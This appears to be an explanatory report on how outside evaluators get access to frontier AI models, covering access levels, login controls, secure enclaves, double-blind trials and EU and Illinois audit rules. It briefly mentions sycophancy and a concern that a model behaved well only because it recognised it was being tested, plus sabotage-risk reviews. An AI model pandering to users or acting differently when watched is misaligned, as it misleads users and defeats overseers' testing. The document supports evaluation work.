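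Access to the weights also lets testers look for evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. A tester with black-box access can only collect conversations in which the model seems to treat conservatives and liberals alike. White-box access lets the tester train a small program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics, so it is less likely to be adjusting its answers to match them. These methods are still imperfect.

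A developer can allow much of this work without sending anyone the weights. The tester submits calculations, the developer's servers run them, and the tester receives only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. This access needs careful design because some results reveal the weights. If a tester knows that a number inside the model is 2, and that multiplying it by a certain weight gives 0.6, the weight must be 0.3. Repeating this for every weight would produce a copy of the model, but sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do much harm.

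*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, rather than deeper access, as the minimum for a useful audit. Black-box access works on any kind of model, shows how the system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than stronger access. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues say. A transcript of a dangerous answer is enough to prove that a model can give it, but access to the weights matters more when a developer claims that its model cannot do something.

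### What testers get in practice

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most evaluators had the same access as the public at the end of 2025, and most of the few with special access still worked through an API. Grey-box and white-box access were very limited. Access has improved somewhat since then. For example, OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning.

Testers often lack time as well as access. Charnock and colleagues report, citing Anthropic's system card, that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it could tell it was being tested. Investigating this requires new tests, which Charnock and colleagues think evaluators usually can't design in three weeks or less.

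Evaluators also struggle with unreliable access. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists very low query limits, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and updates that arrive partway through and invalidate earlier results. An overloaded provider may also switch to a weaker or compressed version of the model without telling anyone, and the tester would then report a single score that mixes results from two models.

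Deeper audits would cost more. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance and gives very rough prices. An audit lasting a few weeks, mainly through an API, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. One lasting several months, with grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews, might cost $1 million or more. At the two highest levels, auditors would watch the whole company continuously for several million dollars a year. Neither level was feasible in January 2026.

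### Ordinary controls

| Control | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A separate login for each person | Shared accounts that hide who did what | A tester who types in requests for a friend |
| Expiry dates | Access that outlasts the work | Misuse before the date |
| Query limits | Heavy use of a stolen or shared login | A few very harmful requests |
| Logging | Misuse that nobody notices | Photographs of a screen |
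| Approved devices | Stolen passwords and tokens | Misuse on an approved device |
| Separate projects | One stolen login that opens everything | Leaks within a project |
| On-site testing | Files that leave the building | Whatever the tester remembers |

These controls are not new, and Charnock and colleagues borrow several from other industries, including temporary accounts that expire automatically and "least privilege", which means giving people only the access their role requires. Such limits kept the theft of METR's API key from doing much damage. The Discord group was able to reach Claude Mythos Preview partly because these limits were apparently missing.

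A query limit has to be high enough for honest testers to do their work. The Sora page made a video about every 50 seconds on one set of credentials. A limit of 20 videos a day per artist would have stopped the page after about 17 minutes, unless other artists had shared their tokens. But an artist experimenting with prompts might also have used up 20 videos in a morning.

A developer that logs every request can investigate a leak, but it also collects the tester's confidential questions. A compromise is to record who connected, from which device and how much they used the model, but not what they asked. Such a log would show an access token suddenly being used in three countries, but it would not reveal a request for help with a weapon.

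On-site testing lets a developer give full access while keeping its files in the building. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares it with company mergers, where a "clean team" may read confidential files but takes no part in decisions those files could improperly influence. Casper and colleagues mention the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Travel makes on-site testing expensive, and testers who work in the developer's office may find it harder to keep their test questions private. Casper and colleagues also suggest that a developer's own staff may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

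### How a secure enclave works

Even with these controls, either the tester has to trust the developer with the questions or the developer has to trust the tester with the model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined. Contracts and promises not to keep logs may not prevent this, because questions can get into training data by accident.

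Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs a computation without showing its contents to the machine's operator. Each chip signs messages using secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The method also uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing a single character of a file changes its hash.

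A test then works like this:

1. The developer and the tester agree to work together, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. That party can switch the machine off, but has no other special power over it.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If the software is open, either side can rebuild it and work out the correct hash for itself. Each side also supplies a new random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a fresh one.
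3. The developer encrypts the weights and the tester encrypts the questions. They send them over connections tied to the signed report, so only that enclave can read them.
4. Both sides review and approve the code for the test. The enclave then decrypts the material in its protected memory and runs the model on the questions. Someone who inspected the machine's memory from outside would find only encrypted data.
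5. The enclave sends the agreed result to whoever is supposed to receive it, then shuts down and destroys its keys.

The approval in step 4 is awkward if the code is itself a trade secret. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying numbers. No operation on the list can send data out of the enclave, so the tester can be confident, without reading the hidden code, that it isn't copying the questions.

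An enclave reduces the need for trust but does not remove it. The chip manufacturer's lowest-level software is closed, and the protection would fail if the manufacturer and the cloud provider worked together against a user. Researchers have also broken into earlier secure chips, for example by measuring side effects of their calculations. Encryption also doesn't protect the model if the agreed output reveals too much. A program that returned the model's internal numbers instead of its answers could let the tester rebuild part of the model.

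### The trial with GPT-2

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this method with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial as the first practical two-organisation test of the enclave in Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI.

Each organisation kept its secret material, either the model or the test questions, on its own server alongside a fake version in the same format. A researcher could write the test using the fakes, without seeing the real material. After both organisations had reviewed and approved the code, the enclave, which ran on Microsoft's cloud service, fetched the real model and questions.

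Both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most about 1.5 billion weights, in place of one of its own. The institute supplied five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions. The aim was to find out whether two organisations could agree on a test and run it this way. Five questions are far too few to measure a model's abilities.

They could, but writing and approving the test took up most of the time. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. The enclave slows a processor by less than 5%.

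The trial left the harder problems unsolved. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole design, which a developer would want to hide for a newer model. Everyone had to be online at the same time. A large model also needs many processors, and the timing of the messages between them might reveal something about how it works. Above all, the trial did not include Claude, so it could not show whether Anthropic would trust an enclave with that model.

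### A commercial model on one processor

In 2026, Google DeepMind piloted double-blind tests on one of its own commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the tests on August 27 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used safety questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. These questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

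In one evaluation, both the developer and the evaluators had information to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the weights, and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

The guarantee still required the evaluators to trust Google, which owned the model they were testing, ran the cloud service and verified the enclave's signed reports. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and rewriting it with open components would have taken too much work, so nobody could check all of it against an approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash. The evaluators still needed to trust Google much less than in an ordinary API test, because Google would have had to cheat deliberately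 to get the questions, whereas an API sends them to the developer automatically.

The tests ran on a single H100 processor with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB and would need at least 13 H100s. Trask and colleagues plan to try the method on larger groups of processors next. The US standards agency, NIST, has agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners.

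An enclave has two further weaknesses for testing pre-release models. First, it proves which software is running, but not that the model inside is the one the developer will sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors compare statistical patterns in the answers of the tested and released models. Second, hiding questions from the developer also hides misuse. A dishonest tester with a helpful-only model in an enclave could ask for help with a cyberattack without the developer knowing. Letting only scores out would prevent this, but it would also stop honest testers from reading the answers.

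### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Many had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese developers had not.

According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories to the code must have independent outsiders evaluate their models unless a model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a lot because few organisations are qualified.

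The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, about four times what Apollo and UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is less specific about the level of access, which must also be "appropriate". Under its opening principles, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues take that to mean grey-box access, along with substantial information about the model's training, safeguards and internal tests. If they are right, an ordinary API account will often not be enough, though they expect the standard to change.

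The code protects confidential material mainly through its security rules. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* explains that developers must protect a model throughout its life against unauthorised release, access or theft, and must address insider threats. Testing before launch is part of a model's life, so a developer could hardly claim that the rules don't cover a tester's account.

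### What Illinois requires

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers must be audited every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

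The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own safety plan without trying to jailbreak its models, so the law does not guarantee that outsiders will test a model before release.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, auditors must get everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published with parts removed. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. To protect its secrets, a developer may require auditors to keep them confidential, read documents on its premises, and limit their notes and copies.

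The complete audit report stays with the developer. DLA Piper (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to see an unredacted copy, although the developer must keep one for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. This leaves fewer copies to steal, but officials may never read the most serious findings unless the auditor can describe them without revealing secrets.

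### Where control weakens a test

Developers can usually restrict who connects, and from where, without hindering testers much, but limits on what testers can ask, or how often, can ruin a test.

Query limits affect a tester's chance of seeing rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10,000 tries and a tester may send 500 requests a day, the chance of seeing it is about 22% in a five-day test and about 63% over 20 business days. Raising the limit to 5,000 requests a day would increase the five-day chance to about 92%. That limit would still be low enough to stop someone from running a busy public website on the tester's token.

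Automatic bans can also stop a test early, so OpenAI switched them off for UK AISI. But *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that special treatment spoils a test of the monitoring, because a tester the system never bans can't find out whether it would catch a criminal. A developer could solve this by giving testers two kinds of account, one exempt from bans and one that looks like any other customer's.

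Limits on notes may weaken the Illinois audits. An auditor who suspects that a developer has left out some incidents might want to compare thousands of log entries, which is hardly possible from memory. The developer could let the auditor run the comparison on a computer in the developer's office and take away only the result.

Some strict confidentiality arrangements have taken very little away from the evaluation. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, it read an unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. In another evaluation, OpenAI did not share its own results with METR but confirmed that they did not contradict METR's findings. The confirmation was useful to METR and gave it almost nothing to leak, although METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

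Restricting public access to a model need not slow its testers. UK AISI published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview within a week of Anthropic restricting access to it, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. But the institute had an established team and had worked with Anthropic before, and a new evaluator might have spent that week getting its accounts approved.
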